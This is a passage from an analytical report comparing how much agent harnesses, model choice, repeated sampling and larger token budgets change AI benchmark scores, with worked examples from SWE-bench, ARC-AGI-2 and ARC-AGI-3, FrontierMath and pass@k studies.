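The next table compares the two effects. The third column gives the smallest and largest gaps, across models, between a model's best and worst harness. The last column gives the smallest and largest gaps, across harnesses, between the best and worst model in a harness.

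| Study | Tasks | Same model, different harness | Same harness, different model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | 100 software repairs | 8.5 to 13.0 points | 2.5 to 5.0 points |
| Zhang, Han and colleagues | 98 scientific analyses | 5.6 to 15.5 | 8.0 to 25.3 |
| Vats and Golev | 50 command-line tasks | 2 to 8 | 4 to 10 |
| Dan and colleagues | 642 software tasks | 0.9 to 7.5 | 6.1 to 12.5 |
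| Lau and colleagues | 100 banking assignments | 0.3 to 2.2 | 1.5 to 3.8 |

The model made more difference than the harness in four of the five experiments. Some of the smaller gaps are hard to tell from chance. In Vats and Golev's study, one task is worth 2 points. Even the largest harness gap in that study, between Goose and OpenCode, is 8 points, with a margin of error that puts it anywhere from 0 to 18.

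The harnesses scored similarly but may have behaved differently. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens as Goose for each solved task. That figure may be unreliable, because each total came from the harness itself and Goose's may leave something out. With one of the models, Goose's count works out at roughly 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for an agent that has to process its instructions and history every time. Lau and colleagues, by contrast, found OpenCode the cheapest of the same three harnesses.

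### Why the shares of variance disagree

Two of these experiments seem to contradict each other. Zhang, Xu and colleagues report that the harness accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model. Dan and colleagues attribute 0.3% of the variance to the harness and 2.7% to the model, about nine times as much.

Part of the disagreement comes from what they measured. Dan and colleagues looked at individual attempts, each either solved or failed. Most of the variation there has nothing to do with the harness or the model: 32% comes from some tasks being harder than others, and 65% from differences between runs that none of these factors explain. A small percentage of such a total can still be a noticeable difference in average scores. Zhang, Xu and colleagues started from the average scores. They computed each model's variance across harnesses and each harness's variance across models, and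 divided one average by the other:

[(29.56 + 12.17 + 13.72) / 3] ÷ [(1.72 + 1.17 + 4.22) / 3] = 18.48 ÷ 2.37 ≈ 7.8

The same formula gives about 0.2 for Dan and colleagues' scores, so the two studies' results still differ widely when measured in the same way.

The choice of models explains much of the rest. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models because they were close together on a coding leaderboard, which kept the ratio's denominator small. They also included a deliberately bare harness, which made the numerator large. If Kimi K2.6 had scored 20 points lower in all three harnesses, switching harness would still have helped every model exactly as much, but the ratio would have fallen from 7.8 to less than 0.2.

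The same thing happens with real scores. One of Dan and colleagues' three models, Inkling, is clearly weaker than the other two, and leaving it out raises the ratio from about 0.2 to about 0.8. The percentage of performance explained by the harness therefore applies only to the particular models and harnesses compared, and it doesn't measure how many points a better harness would add.

The effect of a harness also depends on how much room a model's score has to rise. In Dan and colleagues' experiment, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95% of the tasks in every harness, so no harness could have raised their scores by much. Inkling had more room to improve, and its score varied more, from 84.1% in Pi to 91.6% in OpenCode. On the 51 hardest tasks, it solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

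A ceiling can't explain the banking results, because those scores were all between 52.9 and 56.7 out of 100. The agents seem to have lacked knowledge of the profession. Lau and colleagues found that they did significantly better when the request also explained banking conventions and the expected format, which an experienced banker would know without being told. A harness that runs commands reliably doesn't supply that information. The effect of such a harness depends on how many of the failures come from the harness.

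### Do competent harnesses score alike?

Much of the evidence fits the view that a poor or mismatched harness lowers a model's score substantially, while competent harnesses all do about equally well. The largest gaps appear when one of the harnesses is very general or deliberately bare. Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands, all established tools, produced similar scores on the banking assignments and on most of the command-line tasks. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored about the same in all three of their harnesses, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores were also similar across harnesses if the June entry is excluded.

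The results from SciWorkBench support the claim about mismatches. GLM-5.3-Flash scored 14.1 points higher in Claude Code than in Codex, and Kimi K3 scored 6.6 points higher. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 15.5 points lower in Claude Code, and Seed2.1 Pro scored 5.6 points lower. Averaged over the four models, the difference between the harnesses is only about a tenth of a point, so reporting the average alone would hide the considerable effect that the harness had on each model.

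However, it is hard to tell that a harness is "mismatched" with a model before seeing the scores. Pi was a good harness for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and nothing marked it in advance as a bad match for Inkling. Knowing who built the harness doesn't help either. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Claude Opus 4.6 had its lowest score in Anthropic's own Claude Code, at 58.0%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had its lowest in Google's Gemini CLI. If every low score counts as proof of a mismatch, no result could contradict the theory.

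A fair test would need a measure of how well the model and harness match that doesn't depend on the final score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues suggest one that might work, the share of a model's outputs that the harness can interpret without correcting them, but leave it to future work.

Competent harnesses do not always score alike. A harness that retries failed commands and shortens the context is already reasonable, yet GLM-5.1 gained another 9 points when Zhang, Xu and colleagues added checks and the ability to go back. Kimi K2.6 gained only 1.5 points from the same additions, but it had gained more than the other models from the retries and shorter context. The exact figures are uncertain because the test used only 100 tasks and two runs. It is safest to say that switching between established harnesses usually changes the average score by a few points, with exceptions that nobody can yet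 predict.

Changing the harness can also change which tasks a model solves without changing its average score. In Vats and Golev's study, OpenCode and OpenHands had identical overall pass rates, but on tasks that required writing a program from scratch, OpenHands succeeded in 69% of attempts and OpenCode in 38%. Each harness made only 16 attempts at these tasks, but Hardy and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger collection of results. Across nine benchmarks, they estimated an 84% probability that success on particular tasks depends more on the harness than on the model. For overall scores, the same analysis favoured neither.

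Hardy and colleagues also asked how far a benchmark's ranking of models can be trusted, given that each model was tested in only a few harnesses. Their measure of reliability is

R = V_M / (V_M + V_MH/n_H + V_MT/n_T + V_E/(n_H × n_T))

V_M is the variance due to lasting differences between models. V_MH is the variance from some models suiting some harnesses better, V_MT is the variance from some models suiting some tasks better, and V_E is the remaining noise. The numbers of harnesses and tasks are n_H and n_T. Adding tasks shrinks the V_MT and V_E terms but does not change V_MH/n_H. If V_MH is as large as V_M and everyone uses one harness, reliability cannot exceed 0.5, however many tasks the benchmark contains. With four harnesses, the limit rises to 0.8.

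On the nine benchmarks, reliability ranged from 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking agents (a given model in a given harness) and from 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Adding any number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.1. These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only two or three harnesses, but they explain how a leaderboard can correctly identify the best agent and still mislead readers about which model is best.

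### Harness changes beside model upgrades

For a developer with last year's model, the practical question is whether a better harness can make up for not having this year's. Guo and colleagues' figures for Terminal-Bench 2.0 allow a direct comparison, because several OpenAI models appear in both Terminus 2 and Codex CLI, the command-line version of Codex:

| Model | Terminus 2 | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
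| GPT-5 | 35.2% | 49.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54.0% | 62.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 64.7% | not given |

Codex CLI was the best harness on record for GPT-5 and added 14.4 points, but GPT-5 still scored lower in it than GPT-5.2 did in Terminus 2. Similarly, GPT-5.2 in Codex CLI scored slightly lower than GPT-5.3-Codex in Terminus 2. In both cases, the better harness provided most of the gain that switching to the next model would have.

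The comparison isn't entirely fair to either side. Someone might have built a better harness for GPT-5, and the newer models may have improved partly because OpenAI trained them for this sort of work. The gains can also be combined, as GPT-5.2's score in Codex CLI shows.

On SWE-bench Verified, the gap between a simple harness and a richer one narrowed as Anthropic's models improved:

| Model | Mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with extra tools | Gap |
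|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 points |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 points |

Uncontrolled tests of three models don't establish a trend, and rising scores leave less room for any harness to help. Still, the results are consistent with training having taught the later models to do some of what the richer harness used to do.

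## Leaderboard records set by systems built around existing models

Some of the most striking gains without further training come from teams that built systems around other companies' models and entered them on public leaderboards. These records show that a score is achievable, but they are weak evidence of what caused it, because the team usually changed many things at once, ran the system once, and published because the score was high. They are still worth studying because they involve harder tasks and much larger budgets than most controlled experiments.

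### Puzzles made of coloured grids

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of visual puzzles from ARC Prize, a foundation that runs benchmarks meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule moves what a person might see as particles near a small spaceship's exhaust to its nose. The solver gets two guesses, and a guess is correct only if every cell is right.

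The benchmark's designers chose tasks that resist brute-force search, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). The official human score of 100% means only that at least two of about 400 participants solved each task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* estimates that the average participant solved at most 53% of the tasks.

In December 2025 the AI lab Poetiq held the record with a "refinement loop" built around Google's Gemini 3 Pro, in which the model proposes a solution, the harness checks it and returns feedback, and the model tries again. ARC Prize (2025) verified that this raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost per task rose from $0.81 to about $31. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think, Google's own high-reasoning version, scored 45% at $77.16 per task. The outside harness therefore scored higher than Google's own method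 of using more computation, at less than half the cost.

This record is more informative than most because ARC Prize also published the same model's score without the harness. Poetiq reported similar accuracy with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at roughly $60 per task, so the method probably didn't depend on a quirk of Gemini. Poetiq later claimed 75% with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 for under $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*. But that figure was self-reported, and two months later the highest verified score was still below 75%.

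### Choosing between 29 answers

One independent researcher achieved that verified score of 72.9%. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes the system, which collects up to 29 candidate answers per puzzle from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Eight candidates come from prompts that give the grids as text, ten from prompts that show them as pictures, and eleven from prompts that ask for a program to transform the grid. If the first eight candidates largely agree, the system stops there to save money.

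Otherwise, it pastes all the candidates and their reasoning into one long prompt and gives it to GPT-5.2 three times, each time asking for the two most likely answers. Each first choice earns two points and each second choice earns one. The system submits the two grids with the most points as its guesses.

Land used this procedure instead of a majority vote because the most common answer to a hard puzzle is often wrong. On one puzzle, 12 candidates were the same wrong grid, 8 were another wrong grid, and only one was correct. The responses to the judging prompts showed that the candidates differed only in what happens at the edge of the grid, and the system used its two guesses to cover both possibilities.

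The next table shows the system beside the models inside it and its main rivals at the time.

| System | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | $0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | $2.40 |
| GPT-5.2, highest reasoning setting | 52.9% | $1.90 |
| Poetiq's system with Gemini 3 Pro | 54.0% | $30.57 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% | $15.72 |
| Land's system | 72.9% | $38.99 |

In his abstract, Land compares his system with the "best standalone frontier models" and includes "Gemini 3 Pro at 54.0%", but his own table shows that this entry is Poetiq's system, not a standalone model. A more useful comparison is with GPT-5.2, the strongest model inside Land's system, to which the harness added 20 points for about 20 times the cost. The true multiple may be nearer 10, because Land's own run on the public puzzles cost $19.69 per task, and he blames most of the difference in cost on failed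 calls to OpenAI's servers.

It is less clear which part of the system earned those points. Land emphasises the judging, but his counts from the public run suggest that it played a fairly small part. That run had 167 test grids:

| Way of choosing two guesses from the candidates | Grids solved |
|---|---|
| The two most common answers | 120 (72%) |
| Judging, without new answers | 127 (76%) |
| Judging, with permission to combine candidates into a new answer | 128 (77%) |
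| A perfect choice from the candidates | 144 (86%) |

Simple vote-counting would have solved 72%, so most of the improvement over a single model probably came from having many candidates. It is uncertain whether the candidates also needed to be varied. Of the 130 grids for which the system produced all 29 candidates, 15 had correct answers from only one of the three kinds of prompt, but some of that would happen by chance even if every prompt were the same. Land never ran 29 candidates of one kind for comparison, because each full run cost about $2,400. The headline score comes from a single run for the same reason, so it has no margin of error.

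Land also found that the models did worse on the hardest puzzles when given detailed instructions, such as to identify the objects first, then describe the change, then apply it. He gives no scores for these trials, but the finding contrasts with the early success of "Let's think step by step". These models already reasoned at length by default, so a prescribed method could only change how they reasoned, and it seems to have led many candidates to the same mistake.

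### New models overtook the records

ARC Prize announced Land's result on 3 February 2026. By 12 February, a newer version of Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6%, according to IntuitionLabs, a secondary source. The gain of 39 points over the earlier Deep Think was about twice what Land's harness had added to GPT-5.2.

Some of Deep Think's 39-point advantage comes from writing far more, so training doesn't explain all of it. On one puzzle that both versions solved, ARC Prize counted 96 reasoning tokens from Gemini 3 Pro and 138,000 from Deep Think. Google may have changed the weights, the amount of reasoning, or both.

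Some of the gain may also come from the model's familiarity with the puzzles. While testing Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that its reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt contained only numbers and never mentioned ARC or colours. ARC Prize concluded that the model's training data included plenty of ARC material. A record set by a new model can therefore be as hard to interpret as one set by a new harness.

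Later systems built around models reached 95.1% and 97.9%, according to IntuitionLabs. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% without an outside harness, The Decoder reported in *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. This fits Land's forecast that stronger models would raise his method's score but shrink its lead over the best single model. The lead would also shrink simply because scores are this close to 100%.

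In May 2026, *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) also reported a record in mathematics, 48% (23 of 48 problems) on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems maintained by Epoch AI. Epoch AI ran the test without showing the researchers the problems. The system is a harness around commercially available Gemini models, with no special training. A coordinating agent splits a question into goals and assigns each to a separate workstream, whose agents search the literature, write code and attempt proofs. Other agents review the work and send back anything that doesn't hold up.

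The harness's contribution is the difference between 48% and what the same Gemini models would score alone with a similar budget. With only 48 problems, chance could move the score by about 14 points in either direction, so any estimate of that difference would be rough.

In June, Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected Tier 4 set of 43 problems, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. A correct solution counts as a failure if the official answer is wrong, so the original 48% may be too low. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set, as the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores come from different problems, but corrections alone are unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 50 points.

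### How a harness hid what a model had learned

On ARC-AGI-3, the successor to ARC-AGI-2, evaluators have run the same model in different harnesses, so the results say more about causes. The benchmark consists of simple two-dimensional games without instructions. The player has to discover the goal and the rules by trying things. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scoring rule for each level:

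score = the smaller of 1 and (h/a)²

Here h is the number of actions in the human baseline and a is the number the AI needed. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for that level. Every frontier model scored below 1% when the benchmark appeared in March 2026.

In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI was puzzled, because the same model had finished much longer commercial games. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the low score to ARC Prize's harness repeatedly deleting things the model needed.

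In a game where a door opens only after the player touches a blue tile, a model might touch the tile on move 12, see the door change, and work out the connection in its private reasoning. The harness stores the model's next move and the brief note sent with it, but discards the reasoning. On move 13 the model gets a list of past moves, some short notes and the current screen, and has to work out the game again. This happens after every move.

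The harness also used rolling truncation, dropping the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. By a later level, the harness might have dropped move 12 and, with it, the only evidence that blue tiles matter. The model also spent much of the game with a nearly full context window, which OpenAI says can slightly impair performance.

OpenAI kept the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and replaced truncation with compaction, which kept a summary of what the model had learned. On the benchmark's 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also wrote about a sixth as many output tokens, because it no longer had to start its reasoning from scratch before each move.

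OpenAI gives no separate scores for the two settings, so we can't tell how much of the 25 points came from each. It also ran the test itself. The new score is not comparable with the 30.2% that Claude Opus 5 had just set on the official leaderboard, although The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares them. Official scores come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, and those seem to be harder. In the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the unpublished ones.

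### One model, 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC Prize ran its own comparison when GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026. Its standard harness let the model carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, used OpenAI's features for keeping private reasoning and compacting long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores and total costs on the unpublished games for six levels of reasoning effort. The table shows four of them, with costs rounded to the nearest $100:

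| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7%, $26,100 | 98.6%, $17,300 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,700 | 99.9%, $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,200 | 98.0%, $21,300 |
| None | 35.2%, $49,800 | 96.7%, $23,500 |

The adapter scored higher and cost less at every level. With reasoning effort set to "none", it still beat the best standard run by 34 points. If that setting turns private reasoning off completely, the adapter had little reasoning to keep, and most of the 61-point gain in the last row must have come from how it handled the history. This is only an inference, because ARC Prize does not test the two features separately.

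News reports widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses and that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. Astra therefore scored 55 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in the standard harness, and Astra's best adapter run scored another 37 points above its best standard run.

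### Added ability or a removed handicap?

The harness behind such a jump may have added an ability that the model lacked, or it may have restored the conditions the model was trained for. Better harnesses could keep adding ability in the first case, but in the second the gain comes from removing an obstacle created by the old harness and can't be repeated.

The second interpretation fits OpenAI's two settings better, because they supply no information about the games and no new tools. OpenAI says it trains its models with their earlier reasoning visible and long conversations summarised, so the standard harness put GPT-5.6 Sol in conditions it had not been trained in. The fall in token use also fits, since a model that gets more done with fewer tokens has presumably stopped repeating itself. This could be tested by applying the same two settings to a model that was never trained with them.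 If it gained as much, the training conditions couldn't be the explanation.

OpenAI argues that evaluators should use the settings its models train with and its products use, because a benchmark otherwise measures a situation customers never meet. ARC Prize uses a minimal harness because it wants to compare models from different companies through one interface, which it believes a truly general AI should be able to handle. It also wants to measure the model's intelligence rather than that of the people who wrote the harness. Testing with Duke University illustrated this concern. In a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness had been built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one, The Decoder reported.

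The Duke result is a strong argument against harnesses built for particular games, but it doesn't apply to a general setting any customer can turn on. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted this distinction in his reply to OpenAI. He warned that separate settings for each company create "a potential parity issue", but considered that acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

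That seems the right outcome, because a single minimal harness favours the models that depend least on the features it leaves out. The adapter's 99.9% is the better guide to what a fixed set of weights can do, since each score is a lower bound on that ability and the adapter's is higher.

Other harnesses clearly do more than remove a handicap. Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, ran GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 25 public games inside the Codex harness, where it could write and run programs and store files:

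| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| ARC Prize's standard harness | 13.3% |
| The same, with OpenAI's two settings | 38.3% |
| General-purpose agent in Codex | 89.6% |
| Agent in Codex built for ARC-AGI-3 | 97.9% |

OpenAI measured the first two scores and Rodionov the others, under somewhat different conditions. For example, Rodionov's agents also received the screens as pictures and could take up to 1,500 actions per level. Still, the rise from 38% to 90% is too large to dismiss. A model that can run code can write a simulation of a game and search it for a solution, which goes beyond remembering its earlier thoughts. OpenAI's settings gave a better estimate of what the model can be made to do with roughly the same tools, while Codex changed the tools, so its scores measure something else.

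*ARC-AGI-3* (2026) predicts that the best general ideas from harnesses will end up "behind the model API layer", where the developer supplies them automatically. This happened to chain-of-thought prompting when OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length without being asked. Leaderboards will then attribute the gain to the model.

### A controlled test of one instruction

Rodionov's main experiment changed a single instruction in the general-purpose agent. The baseline instruction was to continue until the task was finished. The "stop-and-report" instruction was to continue only while confident, and otherwise to stop and report the problem. When the model stopped to report, a short script reminded it of the goal and told it to continue, without any person reading the report.

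He also tested two agents with help specific to ARC-AGI-3. One was the stop-and-report agent with a script that restarted a level after the game was lost. The other was an older agent that sorted its records by level and attempt and had to keep a written description of how the game worked. These are the average scores on the 25 public games, usually over three runs:

| Model and effort | Baseline | Stop and report | With scripted restarts | Older ARC-AGI-3 agent |
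|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 34.9% | 45.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 52.4% | 61.4% | 71.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 77.3% | 84.6% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 89.6% | 91.0% | 93.3% | 97.9% |

The new instruction raised the average in all four rows, by 1.4 to 7.3 points, and raised token costs by 2% to 52%. Part of the benefit may come from extra computation, and Rodionov acknowledges he can't separate that from better use of the same computation. But extra computation doesn't explain the third row well, since the score there rose by 6.5 points and the cost by only 2%.

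He had developed the instruction on ARC-AGI-3, so those gains could partly reflect tuning to that benchmark. The instruction also helped in seven of eight comparisons on AGI Maze, a set of labyrinths he had not used to choose it. Its effect on Terminal-Bench's command-line tasks ranged from −1.5 to +2.3 points, which could easily be chance.

The scripted restarts gave the model no new information, since the game description already said to restart after losing and to avoid restarting at other times. Having a script make that decision still closed between a third and three-fifths of the gap between stop-and-report and the older agent. Evidently, even a strong model didn't always make good use of a rule it had been given.

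The table also shows a specialised harness making up for an older model. At extra-high effort, GPT-5.5 in the older ARC-AGI-3 agent scored 71.1%, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol in the plain baseline, but it used about four times as many tokens, weighted by price. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.2% in the specialised harness, with less than half the tokens GPT-5.5 used there.

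## Experiments with repeated attempts and larger token budgets

Many leaderboard systems have a model attempt the same puzzle repeatedly, so part of their success may come from the number of attempts alone. Some experiments isolate this effect by keeping the weights and harness fixed and changing only the number of attempts or the token budget.

### The chance of succeeding at least once

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a task in one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

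coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a model solves a task with probability p = 0.02 on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. As long as p is above zero, the chance that all k attempts fail, (1 − p)ᵏ, shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the model eventually solves the task. Roughly 3/p attempts give a 95% chance of success, which is 150 attempts for p = 0.02 and 30,000 for p = 0.0001.

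All of this assumes a perfect verifier, a check that accepts every right answer and no wrong ones. Without such a check, nobody would know which of the 100 attempts to use. Software that checks formal mathematical proofs comes close to being a perfect verifier.

For a whole benchmark, coverage (or pass@k) is the share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured it with up to 10,000 attempts per problem:

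| Model and benchmark | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, SWE-bench Lite | 15.9% | 56% (250 attempts) |
| Gemma-2B, programming contests | 0.02% | 7.1% (10,000) |
| Pythia-160M, MATH word problems | 0.27% | 57% (10,000) |
| All Pythia models, programming contests | 0% | 0% (10,000) |

These models were small or mid-range even in 2024, but the SWE-bench Lite result beat the best single-attempt system of the time, which scored 43%.

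To get a less noisy estimate, the team counted every possible group of k attempts instead of just one. If c of N attempts at a task are right, the estimate for that task is

1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of N. With 2 right answers in 10 attempts and k = 3, 56 of the 120 possible groups contain no right answer, so the estimate is 53%.

The zeros in the last row don't prove that the task was impossible for Pythia, because after 10,000 failures on a problem, p is probably below 0.03% but not necessarily zero. The 57% for Pythia-160M is also hard to interpret. MATH is scored only on the final answer, which is often a short number, so a model with 10,000 tries will guess some correctly.

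### A verifier's mistakes set a ceiling

Now suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of wrong ones. If p is again 0.02, about 20 out of 1,000 attempts are right, and the verifier accepts them all. It also accepts about 49 of the 980 wrong answers. Only 20 of the 69 accepted answers are right, or 29%. In general,

share of accepted answers that are right = p / (p + f × (1 − p))

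where f is the fraction of wrong answers that the verifier accepts. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the formula, because more attempts produce more right answers and more false positives in the same proportion. A user who takes the first accepted answer has a 29% chance of getting a right one, even though 100 attempts would contain a right answer 87% of the time.

Lowering f to 0.1% would raise the 29% to 95%. Running the same tests twice wouldn't help, because they would accept the same wrong answers again, but adding a second check with independent errors and the same 5% rate would raise the 29% to 89%. A majority vote among the accepted answers could also help if the wrong ones differ from each other.

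Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, looked for this ceiling in real programs. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks with only a few tests each. Those tests served as the verifier, and much larger sets of tests then showed which accepted programs were correct. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A faulty program also removed the digits after each number's decimal point, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

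Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. Some models' accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's single attempts, so these models could not have matched GPT-4o with any number of attempts. Stroebl and colleagues suspect that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write more fragile code. But the formula alone predicts part of this pattern, because a lower p reduces the share of accepted programs that are correct even if f stays the same.

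In their mathematical model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, Llama succeeds in 87% of its attempts at easy tasks, which make up 58% of the benchmark, and in 13% of its attempts at hard ones, so a single attempt is right 56% of the time. The verifier accepts a quarter of all wrong programs. With unlimited attempts and a perfect verifier, Llama would solve every task, but with this verifier its accuracy can't exceed 72%.

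It can be best to stop well before reaching the ceiling. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, the third attempt in this example does more harm than good on average, because after two rejections there is a 97% chance that the task is hard, and on hard tasks most accepted programs are wrong. In the experiment itself, when a wrong program was counted as doing four times as much harm as a right one does good, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown. When wrong programs were counted as less harmful, the best number varied a good deal. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why false positives rose much faster for some models than for others.

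These percentages are specific to old models and unusually thin tests, but the ceiling applies to any model that resamples until an imperfect verifier accepts an answer. Imperfect tests also cast some doubt on the 56% for SWE-bench Lite, because the same tests picked out the successful attempts and graded them. Any wrong repair that passed would have counted as a success, and a programmer with a new bug wouldn't have those tests. Brown and colleagues checked for a related problem, tests that gave inconsistent results on the same code. They found such tests in 11.3% of the tasks, but leaving those tasks out made little difference.

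Many tasks have no automatic verifier. Brown and colleagues tried three ways of choosing an answer to MATH problems without one: a majority vote and two methods that use a reward model, which is trained to score answers. As the number of attempts rose from 100 to 10,000, the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but the largest improvement in accuracy from any of the three methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The extra coverage comes from correct answers that are too rare to win a vote. A better verifier might find them, because the reasoning behind such answers usually seems to be sound. The team read 105 chains of thought that led to correct answers on GSM8K and found that over 90% were valid.

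### Why the returns look like a straight line

Charts of coverage usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each step multiplies the number of attempts by ten. The middle of the curve often looks straight on such a chart, even though the formula for a single task does not give a straight line. For example, a task with p = 0.1 has a coverage of 65% after 10 attempts and almost 100% after 100, so further attempts add almost nothing.

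The straight line comes from averaging over tasks of very different difficulty. Imagine a benchmark of five tasks with p = 0.1, 0.01, 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001:

| Attempts per task | Average coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2% |
| 10 | 15% |
| 100 | 35% |
| 1,000 | 55% |
| 10,000 | 75% |
| 100,000 | 93% |

From 10 to 10,000 attempts, each tenfold increase adds about 20 points because it makes roughly one more task solvable. The full curve is S-shaped, flattening at the bottom, where even the easiest task is still difficult, and at the top, where few unsolved tasks remain.

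Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked out the general condition. They proved that, for a large number of attempts,

−log(average coverage) ≈ A × k⁻ᵇ

if (and, under mild assumptions, only if) the density of tasks with a very small p is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. A is a constant. Once most tasks are solved, the left side is close to the share still unsolved. A small b means that the benchmark contains many extremely hard tasks, so progress is slow. If b is 0.3, for example, ten times as many attempts only halve the remaining failures.

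Data from Pythia models on 128 MATH problems fitted this account. With more attempts, the chance of failure fell exponentially on each problem, while the average over problems fell much more slowly. An evaluator can therefore estimate the spread of single-attempt success rates and use it to predict the results of far more attempts. In simulations, Schaeffer and colleagues got equally accurate predictions this way with roughly 100 to 10,000 times less inference compute.

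Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) points out that a straight line on this kind of chart is less impressive than it looks. Each equal gain requires multiplying the computation again, which is typical of brute force. A model that reasons for longer should therefore be judged by whether it beats simple repetition. OpenAI's launch chart for o1 couldn't show whether it did, because the horizontal axis had no numbers.

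Forethought suggests looking at how the curve moves from one system to the next. If it shifts to the left, the new system needs less computation, by a constant factor, to reach the same score. A steeper slope or a higher plateau is a more important improvement. In Brown and colleagues' experiments, models from the same family had curves of similar slope, and the better models' curves were mostly just further to the left.

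### Budgets of up to 100 million tokens

Independent attempts each start from scratch, while a single long attempt can build on earlier work. McFadyen and colleagues at the AI Security Institute tested both. Their main experiment covered three generations of models from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). They ran these models on five benchmarks and added earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, which brought the total to 12 models, the newest from April 2026.

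All the models in the main experiment used the same simple harness. The harness compacted the working history once it passed 130,000 tokens. After submitting an answer, the model could revise it or try another approach, up to 999 times. If a separate model judged three or more submissions in a row to be equivalent, the harness ended the attempt.

Each model attempted every task five times without feedback, receiving only confirmation that the harness had saved its answer. It made another five attempts with feedback on whether its answer was correct or, on HealthBench, how many points it had earned. Each attempt with feedback ended once the model submitted a fully correct answer.

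The table shows the average gain from raising the usual budget to the largest one tested. The average combines attempts with and without feedback, and the figures after ± are the reported spread. Where published budgets vary, the highest is the baseline.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
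| Humanity's Last Exam | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
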